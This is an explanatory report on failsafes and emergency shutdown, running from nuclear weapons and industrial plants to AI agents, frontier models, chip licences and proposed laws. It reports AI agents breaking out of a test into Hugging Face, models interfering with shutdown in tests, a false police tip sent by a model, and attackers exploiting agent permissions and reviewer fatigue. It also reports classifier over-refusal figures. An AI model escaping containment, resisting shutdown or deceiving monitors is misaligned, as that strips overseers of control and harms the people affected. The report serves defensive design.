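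Citizendium's *Weak link-strong link* reports that designers place two sets of links in series to meet the one-in-a-million limit, and make the sets very different to avoid common-cause failures. Sandia National Laboratories likewise requires the layers of protection to have independent causes of failure. If each set failed in one accident in 1,000, multiplying the probabilities as above would give exactly one in a million. This calculation is more credible for a fire than for an attack on a chemical plant, because an attacker can look for a flaw that the layers of protection share.

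Because the links don't check who is giving the order, weapons also have coded locks called permissive action links, which prevent arming or firing until someone enters an authorised code, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine. Requiring at least two people to act together adds protection. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013) covers the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons in one policy.

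Failsafes and security can both conflict with the requirement that a weapon always work when it is needed. In the late 1950s the US Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads because the switch might fail and stop the weapon from working. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, said that the Air Force later set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros because it worried that the real codes might not be available in a crisis. The Air Force has disputed this. If Blair was right, the locks gave almost no security.

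Weaver notes that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authorization. That record is weaker evidence that the links and locks work than it seems, because the dozens of accidents before the modern design caused no nuclear detonations either.

The approach is also hard to copy elsewhere. A weapon that has disabled itself is both safe and secure, so the same response works for accidents and attacks. But a waterworks or an insulin pump that disabled itself would put people in danger.

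### Combining safety and security in industrial plants

Industrial plants mostly combine failsafes with security by isolating the failsafes from other systems. The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks, locking their controllers in cabinets, and never connecting the computers that program them to any other network.

Other systems may still need data from the failsafe. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway for this, a device that lets data out but nothing in. The waterworks could use one to send readings from its chlorine monitor to the AI's server. An attacker who took over the server would see the readings but couldn't send anything back to the monitor. But staff can't update the monitor over that connection either, so they have to visit it with a USB drive. The drive could carry malware, so the FBI also advises scanning every drive first.

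Some safety controllers have a physical key switch that determines whether anyone can change their programs. A remote attacker can't turn a key, but staff can forget to turn it back after maintenance. The FBI therefore advises plants to audit their keys and to show operators an alarm whenever a switch is in the programming position.

Stopping a plant and restarting it need different levels of security. The waterworks might use these rules:

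| Command | Protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, using a button at the pump | No login | A delay could harm people, and only someone on the site can press the button |
| Stop, from a remote computer | Login | An attacker could send the command from anywhere, and the button still works if the login fails |
| Restart | Login, after a check of the cause | A restart is rarely urgent and could repeat the harm |
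| Change the dose limit | Physical key and two people | A wrong limit weakens the protection until somebody notices |

These rules work only if stopping is safe. If the button stopped only the chlorine pump, untreated river water would flow to the town, so the button also has to close the outlet valve.

Plants also need a joint incident plan for safety and security staff. CISA and its partners want such plans to cover attacks on an AI system as well as failures. Otherwise, safety engineers might restart equipment that security staff have not yet checked for signs of an attack, much as the Petro Rabigh plant restarted in June.

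### Joint methods and standards

STPA-Sec is a method for finding safety and security problems in a single analysis. William Young and Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25, developed it from Leveson's earlier safety method. A team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, the team asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or applied for the wrong length of time. The team then looks for possible causes, accidental or deliberate.

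For the waterworks' stop command, the team would find that a missing command is dangerous when the dose is too high. A broken cable, an expired certificate or an attacker who blocks the message could each cause a missing command. A dirty sensor or a false reading from an attacker could trigger an unnecessary command, which is harmful because it cuts off the town's water. The same analysis therefore reveals the first two conflicts, but it doesn't produce probabilities, so the team still has to decide which causes matter most.

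IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, restricts security measures that could block safety actions. Login requirements must not prevent a safety system from acting, and the control system must not lock accounts that operators need for essential functions, even temporarily. The series also requires plants to divide their equipment into zones and control the connections between zones. Safety equipment should have its own zone. If a plant can't separate it, the plant must treat the whole shared zone as safety-related.

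IEC 62443 grades protection by the attacker it should withstand, from casual or accidental misuse at security level 1 to a skilled and well-funded team at level 4. Safety integrity levels (SILs) are based on failure rates, so security level 3 is not equivalent to SIL 3.

IEC TR 63069 (2019) is a technical report that gives non-binding guidance on using the safety and security standards for industrial plants together. It recommends that security measures protect the safety system, that safety measures do not weaken security, and that the safety and security teams resolve any conflicts between the measures. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), which covers the security of road vehicles, requires manufacturers to rate how feasible each attack would be and the harm it could do to safety, finances, operations and privacy. It also requires them to keep their security specialists in contact with related teams,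 such as those responsible for safety.

There is little evidence about how well any of these methods and standards prevent harm. The published support for STPA-Sec is mostly case studies in which analysts apply it to a system and report the problems they find. Finding more problems is useful, but it doesn't show that fewer accidents or attacks will follow.

Better evidence would be slow to collect. Suppose that each year attackers reach the safety system at one plant in 1,000, and that following a standard halves this rate. After ten years, 1,000 plants that followed the standard would have had about five such attacks, and 1,000 that didn't would have had about ten. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Companies that adopt a standard early may also be more careful in other ways.

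Mock attacks, like those on DARPA's helicopter, can give some evidence within weeks. A test of both safety and security would have to check that the attackers can't disable the failsafe or trip it at will, and that an operator can still stop the plant after every certificate has expired.

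## What is a failsafe for an AI agent that acts through software?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, databases and payment systems, which it uses to carry out a task in many steps. An operator can stop an agent within a second by ending its process. But unlike a train, which stays where it is once stopped, an agent may have effects that continue after it stops, on computers that the operator doesn't control.

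### A batch of payments stopped halfway

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 100 suppliers £2,000 each. For each invoice, the agent writes "in progress" in the company's accounts, sends a payment instruction to the bank, waits for a reference number, records it, and marks the invoice "paid". After ten minutes, an employee notices that one payment went to a bank account that the supplier had supposedly switched to the day before. The employee ends the agent's process while it is working on invoice 60.

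| Invoices | Company's accounts | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | Paid | The money has gone |
| 41 to 59 | Paid | The payments are pending and will go out at 5 p.m. |
| 60 | In progress | Unknown |
| 61 to 100 | Unpaid | No instruction |

Ending the process prevented 40 further payments but didn't restore a safe state. The bank will still send the 19 pending payments, worth £38,000, unless someone cancels them. Nobody can tell from the company's accounts whether the agent stopped just before or just after it sent the instruction for invoice 60. If the company restarts the agent, it may pay that supplier twice if it treats the invoice as unpaid, or not at all if it treats the invoice as paid.

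This batch is in a safe state when the bank holds no unchecked payments and the company's accounts match the bank's. To reach that state after the agent has stopped, somebody has to hold the pending payments, ask the bank about invoice 60 and check the 40 payments that have cleared. The agent shouldn't do this, because it may be the part that failed. The company therefore needs a person or a simpler program with separate access to the bank.

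### Limiting the damage

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with cybersecurity agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. In one of their fictional scenarios, a procurement agent can use a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses the agent's permissions to approve payments. No alert goes off, because the payments look like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs.

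One protection is to refuse by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for shared computers. The company's payment tool could reject any bank account that isn't on an approved list, so the payment to the changed account would fail. The agencies want systems to check permissions at every request, since a permission checked only at start-up may be out of date.

This rule belongs in the payment tool, not just in the agent's instructions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in August 2026 that an agent can lose important instructions during a long task, when the system compresses the text the model is working from. An agent told never to pay a changed account without approval might no longer have that instruction by the 50th invoice, but the payment tool would still enforce the rule.

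Limits on amounts and rates reduce the loss from errors that the list doesn't catch. The agent in the example makes a payment every ten seconds. If the tool allowed only 20 payments an hour, the agent could have paid out at most £40,000 before the employee noticed, instead of about £120,000. The limit should apply to the company's bank account, because five agents with separate limits could pay out £200,000 an hour between them. Even a shared limit does little against small errors that continue for months.

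Expiring credentials limit how long an agent can act. A credential is the digital key that an agent uses to prove its identity to another system. The agencies recommend issuing credentials that expire when the job is complete. If each credential lasts ten minutes, the agent needs a constant supply of new ones. This is the closest equivalent to Westinghouse's brake, because any break in the supply stops the agent once its current credential expires. An agent that had just received a ten-minute credential could still make another 60 payments, compared with six for a one-minute credential.

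Expiry doesn't cancel payments already pending at the bank. The program that cancels them needs its own credential, or the measure that stops the agent will lock out that program too.

### Undoing an action

An action is easiest to undo before it takes effect. The agent could place its payments in a queue, and a separate program could check them before sending them to the bank. The queue has to hold each payment long enough for someone to catch a mistake and cancel the payment. Suppose a monitor takes up to 15 minutes to flag a problem, an employee takes up to another 30 to respond, and cancelling takes five. The company can then cancel any payment that the queue holds for more than 50 minutes.

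Databases have long avoided half-changed records by grouping several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. The database typically writes its intended changes to a log first, so after a crash it can complete or undo any unfinished work. A transaction could keep the company's own accounts consistent, but it can't withdraw an instruction already sent to the bank.

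The payment tool can deal with that gap by giving each payment a unique number, if the bank ignores any second instruction with the same number. The tool can then safely resend the instruction for invoice 60. If the bank already has it, nothing happens, and if not, the supplier gets paid once.

Once an action is complete, the only remedy may be a second action that offsets it. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long job into steps and pairing each step with another that compensates for it. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps for the work already done.

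Developers now want something similar for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions into chunks that an operator can reverse together. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI argue, in a framework the Consensus cites, that stopping an agent isn't enough without a way to reverse its effects.

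But a compensating step doesn't always work. The company can't make a recipient forget an email. It can ask for its £2,000 back, but an honest supplier may take weeks to return the money and a fraudster won't return it.

Restoring a saved copy, or checkpoint, can make things worse. Suppose the company restores its accounts to how they were just before the batch started. This erases the record of 59 payments but doesn't bring back the money or cancel the pending payments. If the agent then starts again and the bank doesn't check for duplicates, the company will pay those 59 invoices twice, at a cost of £118,000. The recovery program therefore has to compare the restored accounts with the bank's records before anyone restarts the agent.

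The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend being able to restore an earlier version of the agent that is known to behave well. This helps if an update caused the fault, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

Rollback also depends on someone noticing the problem in time. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia in July 2026. Anthropic said the tip went undetected for 72 days. By then, restoring a checkpoint from before the tip would erase ten weeks of legitimate work and would not retract the tip.

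### Asking a person

The agencies' most direct advice on failsafes is to configure agents to stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. But an agent may be wrong without being uncertain. The agencies warn that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly, rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

The agencies therefore say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. The company could require an employee to approve every payment that goes to a new account or exceeds £5,000. If three of the 100 payments meet either condition, the employee has time to phone each supplier, whereas an employee who had to approve all 100 would probably start clicking "approve" without reading.

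Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, have both identified this approval fatigue as a central weakness of human oversight. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it, for example by giving reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Anthropic's data on its own agents is a little more encouraging, because experienced users interrupt the agent more often, even though they also let more actions through automatically. This suggests that people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience, but it doesn't show that they interrupt the right actions.

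The reviewer also needs choices other than "continue" and "stop". IBM's AGENTSAFE framework has a "containment ladder" that matches the response to the seriousness of the problem. The mildest response slows the agent's use of tools, a stronger one cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and the last shuts it down permanently. For the payments agent, one suspicious account number might justify holding that payment, while several in a row would justify ending the batch.

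### When the checker crashes

Each of these controls relies on another component, which can also fail. The agencies recommend planning for errors and system failures, but they don't specify what each control should do when the component it relies on stops working. The designer has to decide whether the control should then block or allow the agent's action.

| Control | Component that crashes | Safe result | Unsafe result |
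|---|---|---|---|
| Default refusal | The program that approves each request | The payment tool rejects the request | The tool relies on an old approval |
| Amount and rate limits | The counter | Payments stop until the counter recovers its saved total | The counter restarts at zero and gives the agent a new allowance |
| Staged payments | The program that checks the queue | The payments stay in the queue | The payments go out because nobody objected |
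| Checkpoints | The program that saves the accounts | The agent waits until a save succeeds | The agent carries on with no recent copy to restore |
| Expiring credentials | The service that issues them | The agent loses access when its current credential expires | The bank accepts expired credentials to avoid an interruption |
| Escalation to a person | The system that alerts the reviewer | The payment waits, and the tool eventually cancels it | The payment goes ahead after a time limit |

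The unsafe results come from ordinary programming choices. A developer might let the payment counter restart at zero after a crash because that is the simplest way to write it. An agent limited to 20 payments an hour could then pay all 100 invoices in under an hour if it crashed every ten minutes.

The safe results also have a drawback. The agencies recommend that a central service check every request from every agent. If that service crashes and the tools refuse all requests, every agent in the company stops at once, many of them halfway through a task. The payment tool should therefore check permission before it starts an invoice, then finish or cancel that invoice even if the service crashes in the meantime.

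A company can switch off each checker during a trial with fake payments to see which result it gets. It has to test separately what happens when a checker keeps running but gives wrong answers.

### Isolation and the Hugging Face incident

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls which files and networks the agents can reach. A sandbox can prevent many accidents, but it is a failsafe only if the agent's work stops when the sandbox fails.

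In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test reached outside systems and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, including this attack.

The agents kept working after the isolation failed. A failsafe would have ended the test at the first contact with an outside system. One way to build this is to let the agents run only while they receive a regular signal from a separate monitor that watches the boundary. The monitor stops sending the signal if it detects a forbidden connection. The signal also stops if the monitor crashes or loses power, so those failures end the test too. This doesn't protect against connections the monitor can't detect.

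In a statement about recent incidents, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC said that detecting such events afterwards would not be enough. The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC advises organisations to block network connections by default where possible and not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. It also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the sandbox, so organisations should use several layers of isolation and check them regularly.

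The NCSC sets out four levels of network restriction. At the lowest, the agent can connect to anything, and at the highest it has no outside connection and the model runs on local machines. Turner also reports a suggestion that organisations at first run agents only during office hours, when people can intervene, and let them work overnight or at weekends once the controls have proved effective.

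The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. This may mean ending the agent's process and cutting its access to the network and the model's servers. For the payments agent, pulling the plug would prevent new instructions but leave the 19 pending payments at the bank. If the recovery program shared the agent's network connection, cutting that connection would also stop the program from cancelling them. The recovery program therefore needs a separate connection, or an employee needs a phone number for the bank.

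### Refusals and restricted models in chat systems

A chat system that only produces text has a simpler safe state, because it can refuse to answer. Many systems also have a classifier, a separate model that checks the user's request or the main model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. If the classifier crashes, the system can refuse every request or let every request through unchecked.

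Another option is to pass the conversation to a model with fewer dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it used classifiers to block content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes blocked harmless conversations, and let users continue those with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which it considered less risky in this area. This resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler controller takes over from a more capable one, but nobody has proved that the older model is safe.

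False refusals are the chat system's version of false trips. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that an earlier version of these classifiers cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them. If each of those users spent five minutes rewording the question or looking elsewhere, they would lose about 317 hours a day in total.

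Refusing a request can put someone at risk as well as waste their time. For example, someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix may need the answer to stay safe. A restricted model can still help them, so transferring the conversation to one usually does less harm than refusing, provided that the second model doesn't share the flaw that triggered the transfer.

Both fallbacks work less well once an agent has started to act. If a model refused to continue at invoice 60, the company would still have the half-changed record and pending payments. A replacement model would have to work out from the accounts what the first one had done, and a less capable model is more likely to get this wrong. Refusing before the task begins is safer. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, refused some high-risk tasks completely, asked the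 user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, and required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

### Do agents have verified fallbacks?

Engineers can prove that a car with working brakes will stop within a certain distance on a dry road. People often say that software agents lack any fallback of this kind, and this is broadly true of an agent that can browse the web, write emails and use whatever tools it finds. Its effects depend on what other people and programs do next, so nobody can calculate which situations a fallback could recover from.

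The claim is less convincing for an agent with a narrow task. The company's engineers can state exactly what the payment tool must never do: pay an invoice twice, pay an account that isn't on the list, or exceed the approved total. A tool that enforces these rules could be far smaller than the seL4 kernel, so engineers could realistically prove that it works. The agent could then issue any instruction without breaking the rules, just as the fast program in Sha's sorting example could not lose an item from the list.

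The fallback can also be simple, and it doesn't need AI. It stops releasing payments from the queue, compares the accounts with the bank's records, and gives an employee a list of the differences.

Failures are also easier to test in software than in robots, because engineers can copy software and rehearse a failure as often as they like. It would be impractical for a car company to make a real car fail at every point on a journey. The agent handles each invoice in four steps, so a batch of 100 has 400 steps. An automated test could stop a copy of the system after each step and check that the fallback restores the accounts.

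These proofs and tests don't cover whether a payment is deserved, so the verified tool would still pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. The tool also relies on the bank to reject duplicates and honour cancellations, and the company can't prove that the bank will. Physical fallbacks have similar gaps. The proof about the car's brakes doesn't cover a wet road, and Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while carrying out its fallback. But engineers know the physics of braking, while most of the tasks companies want to give agents have no comparable set of rules.

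The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest using one AI agent to check another's tasks against company policy. This may catch some errors, but language models often make the same mistakes, so the second agent adds monitoring without providing a verified fallback.

Bengio and colleagues list runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Their research priorities include real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene in a running agent, which suggests that runtime assurance is much less settled for agents than for aircraft. They consider systems of several agents among the least mature areas. If one agent approves invoices and another pays them, stopping the first doesn't stop the second from paying invoices that were approved by mistake.

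For now, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. To follow this advice, the company should let the agent prepare payments but require a person or a verified tool to release them.

Bengio and colleagues caution that their principles address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The principles don't cover an agent that works as its developers built it but pursues the wrong goal. Such an agent could obey every rule in the payment tool and still favour some suppliers by always paying the others late.

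## Can a frontier AI system be shut down in an emergency?

Ending one process stopped the payments agent, but a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) may run as thousands of copies in several data centres while its developer trains the next version. In an emergency shutdown, the operator or an authority deliberately halts such a system. People often call this a kill switch, but no single switch stops every part of the system.

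### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

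The shutdown lasted 18 days. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

This is good evidence that a cooperating developer can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people within hours. But the order covered only who could use the models, so it did not test whether Anthropic could stop the servers, halt a training run or deal with a copy outside its control.

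### What a shutdown has to reach

User access is the easiest part to cut off. When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse the requests. Cutting off customers doesn't affect agents that the developer runs itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so closing every customer account would not have stopped them.

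Cutting off one model may not stop a customer's agent either. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. In the Arizona Daily Star article *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that a harness can be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the first.

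Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a shutdown. That may be true of an agent nobody can find, but most useful agents also need accounts on other people's systems. If a bank revokes an agent's credentials, the agent can't make payments through that account, whichever model it uses. The next step is therefore to revoke agents' credentials and cut their network links.

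Some companies already sell tools for shutting down AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the tool then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft, which sells the tool, claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the tool can't block credentials it doesn't control.

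An article in the Arizona Daily Star quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that stopping AI in one building or data centre could be "trivially easy", because someone could cut the power or the internet connection. Stopping a model that runs in many places is harder. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that AI companies spread their systems across data centres around the world and equip them with backups that preserve work during an outage.

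Backups that keep an AI system running when equipment fails can also undo a shutdown. When a server stops, the software that manages the data centre may restart its work on another machine, even if someone stopped the server on purpose. The operator therefore has to turn off automatic restarts before stopping the servers. The operator also needs a list of every place where the model is running, including rented servers. The companies that own the rented servers can also shut them off, which helps if the developer can't or won't act.

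Training runs need their own shutdown procedure because they have no customers to disconnect. Developers normally save copies of the model at regular intervals during training. If they save one every hour, stopping the run loses at most an hour of work, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would for a model that hospitals and banks are using. But if the model practises by controlling tools, the shutdown must also stop the programs and close the network connections it was using. The saved copies remain on disk, and anyone with access to them and enough computing power could start the model again.

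Developers lose control completely once somebody else has a copy of the weights. A thief can run a stolen copy on other servers. Anyone can download openly released weights, run the model without contacting the developer and pass it on. The developer can delete its own copy and withdraw the download link, but it can't recall copies that people already have. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* distinguishes stopping a company's own AI service from stopping every copy of a model elsewhere.

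Authorities could still find some of these copies. The largest models need many specialised chips, so a cloud company might notice one running on its servers and switch it off, but smaller models can run on a laptop. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says that AI is already on phones, on laptops and in data-centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. The last reliable chance to prevent harm from an openly released model is before its release.

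### Stop commands and renewable permissions

An operator can stop a system by sending it a command or by not renewing its permission to run. A stop command works only if someone sends it and the system receives and obeys it. With a renewable permission, the system stops when renewals stop, much as a train's air brakes engage when they lose air pressure and an agent loses access when its credentials expire.

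Suppose a model runs on 20 groups of servers, and each group receives and obeys a stop command 99% of the time. If the groups fail independently, the probability that all 20 stop is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

At least one group would therefore keep running in about 18% of shutdowns. Resending the command would help if the failures were random, but a group that had lost its network connection would miss the second command too.

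With a renewable permission, a group that loses its connection stops by itself when the permission expires. Suppose each permission lasts 60 minutes and the servers renew it every 10 minutes. If the operator stops issuing permissions, every group stops within an hour, including those it can no longer contact.

However, a fault in the permission service can also stop everything. In this example, the servers can keep running through an outage of up to 50 minutes, because each permission has at least that long left when its renewal is due. If permissions lasted five minutes and the servers renewed them every minute, the model would stop sooner in a real emergency, but a fault lasting more than four minutes could shut it down everywhere. A sensible design uses a stop command for speed and a renewable permission as a backup.

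Renewable permissions also don't detect an emergency. If a computer renews them automatically, a dangerous model will keep running until somebody tells the computer to stop renewing them. Renewals could instead depend on a monitor that reports normal behaviour, but then a dangerous model will keep running if the monitor misses the danger.

Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that AI models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests, so shutdown must not depend on the model's cooperation. The switch and the permission service should be on machines that the model can't change, and the servers should enforce the result whatever the model does.

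### Chips that need a licence

A developer could ignore its own permission service, and a thief would remove it from a stolen model. Some researchers have therefore proposed building the permission check into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an AI chip that would need a valid "operating license" to run, according to Axios.

A second proposal from the same year gives more detail on who would control the licence. According to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, a small extra processor on each AI chip would hold a cryptographic certificate, and the chip could disable itself if anyone tried to modify it. A passage Slashdot quoted suggests that a regulator could renew the licence periodically while the chip's manufacturer administered it. A chip with an expired or false licence would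 slow down or stop working.

The regulator could issue such a licence by signing a short message that names the chip and gives an expiry date. The chip checks the signature, as a server does with a signed model file, and stops running after that date. The chip needs a clock its owner can't turn back, or a counter that allows a fixed number of calculations for each licence.

The length of a licence determines how useful it is in an emergency. Suppose a regulator issues 30-day licences to 100,000 chips, with expiry dates spread evenly over the month. If it stopped renewing them, only about 23,000 chips would have stopped after a week. That would be too slow for an emergency, though it would still be a strong penalty for a company that broke the rules. One-hour licences would work faster, but every chip would need almost constant contact with the regulator.

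The licence also doesn't identify a dangerous model. A chip can't distinguish a rogue agent from a program that analyses X-rays unless it also checks which software is running, which would require attestation or something similar. Without that check, the regulator would have to stop everything on the chip. Any requirement would also probably apply only to new chips, leaving existing ones unrestricted for years.

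Chip licences would give attackers a valuable target. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could keep banned chips running indefinitely, and someone who disabled the licensing service could shut down every chip that depended on it. The service would be a single point of failure for otherwise unconnected hospitals, banks and power companies. The 2024 proposal acknowledges that criminals might exploit the mechanism.

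In August 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected the idea of building kill switches into its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. He said that software for finding or erasing a phone remotely differs from a hardware kill switch because the phone's owner chooses to use it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off.

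Designers could reduce these risks by requiring three of five separate organisations to sign each licence. One stolen key would then not be enough to forge a licence, and renewals could continue with two organisations offline. Longer licences would give engineers more time to repair the service but would also delay a shutdown. These measures make the system safer, but they don't remove the underlying problem that the chips would obey a remote party their owners don't control.

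US chip-security legislation has focused on smuggling. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported. This could show that a chip had reached a banned country, but it would not switch the chip off. Under the bill, officials would also study further security mechanisms, which could lead to stronger controls.

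On 28 September 2026, Nvidia launched Sentry, which IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes as hardware-level protection meant to monitor AI agents and quarantine any that go outside their boundaries.

### Rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act contains a stop requirement that does not yet apply. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This is close to a failsafe, except that a person has to trigger it. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and failsafe plans as ways to achieve this.

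An amending law has delayed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Articles 14 and 15 apply to a system because of how an organisation uses it, so a frontier model isn't covered merely because it is powerful. Article 93 is more relevant because it lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary and appropriate. The Commission's AI Office has held powers under this article since 2 August 2026, according to a blog post by Alex Goryachev. A recall would remove a model from the market, but it wouldn't stop the developer from running it internally or affect copies people had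 already downloaded.

### Proposals in the United States

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

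Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, each company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, suspend or end users' access, and shut the model down completely. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out a government order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill's definition includes:

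- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down the AI
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- an AI concealing its abilities or actions from a monitor
- an AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could therefore act before anyone died. But a failed attempt to shut the system down counts as an incident, so in some cases the government would learn that a shutdown was needed because an earlier attempt had failed.

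The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could leave out an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke in. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Congress could settle the question by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

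Read literally, the revenue rule would also exclude a new model that earned nothing in the previous year, although the Secretary could change the definitions through rulemaking. The bill describes covered companies as those that offer AI through a hosted service or something similar, which may not include a company that only publishes model weights for others to download.

After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where feasible and confirm that it had complied. The government would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical records. Keeping the weights helps investigators find out what went wrong, but the company must store them securely so that nobody can restart the model.

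Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company covered, that is about 15 times its average daily revenue from the technology. For a company earning 100 times as much, it is about 15% of daily revenue, which might not be enough to make it comply.

Congress had made little progress by the end of September. The Indian Express described the bill as stalled. ITPro reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, and that Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents.

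In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down both training runs and the models they controlled. On 18 September 2026 he ordered experts to recommend emergency shutdown mechanisms for frontier models. According to Financial Express, the order also calls for independent checks that the mechanisms keep working. The order does not itself require any company to install a shutdown mechanism.

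### Who decides, and on what evidence

These measures give the decision to different people and require different evidence.

| Measure | Who decides | Evidence needed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Commerce Department | The letter gave no specific details | A court challenge, which Anthropic did not bring |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that a covered incident has occurred | The Secretary, and a federal appeals court |
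| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | None specified | None specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | The EU's Court of Justice can review fines |

Developers also set their own shutdown rules. OpenAI told members of Congress on 2 September that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify an alert before a shutdown, according to Goryachev. In that time, 1,000 agents that each act every ten seconds could take 180,000 actions. OpenAI also said it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

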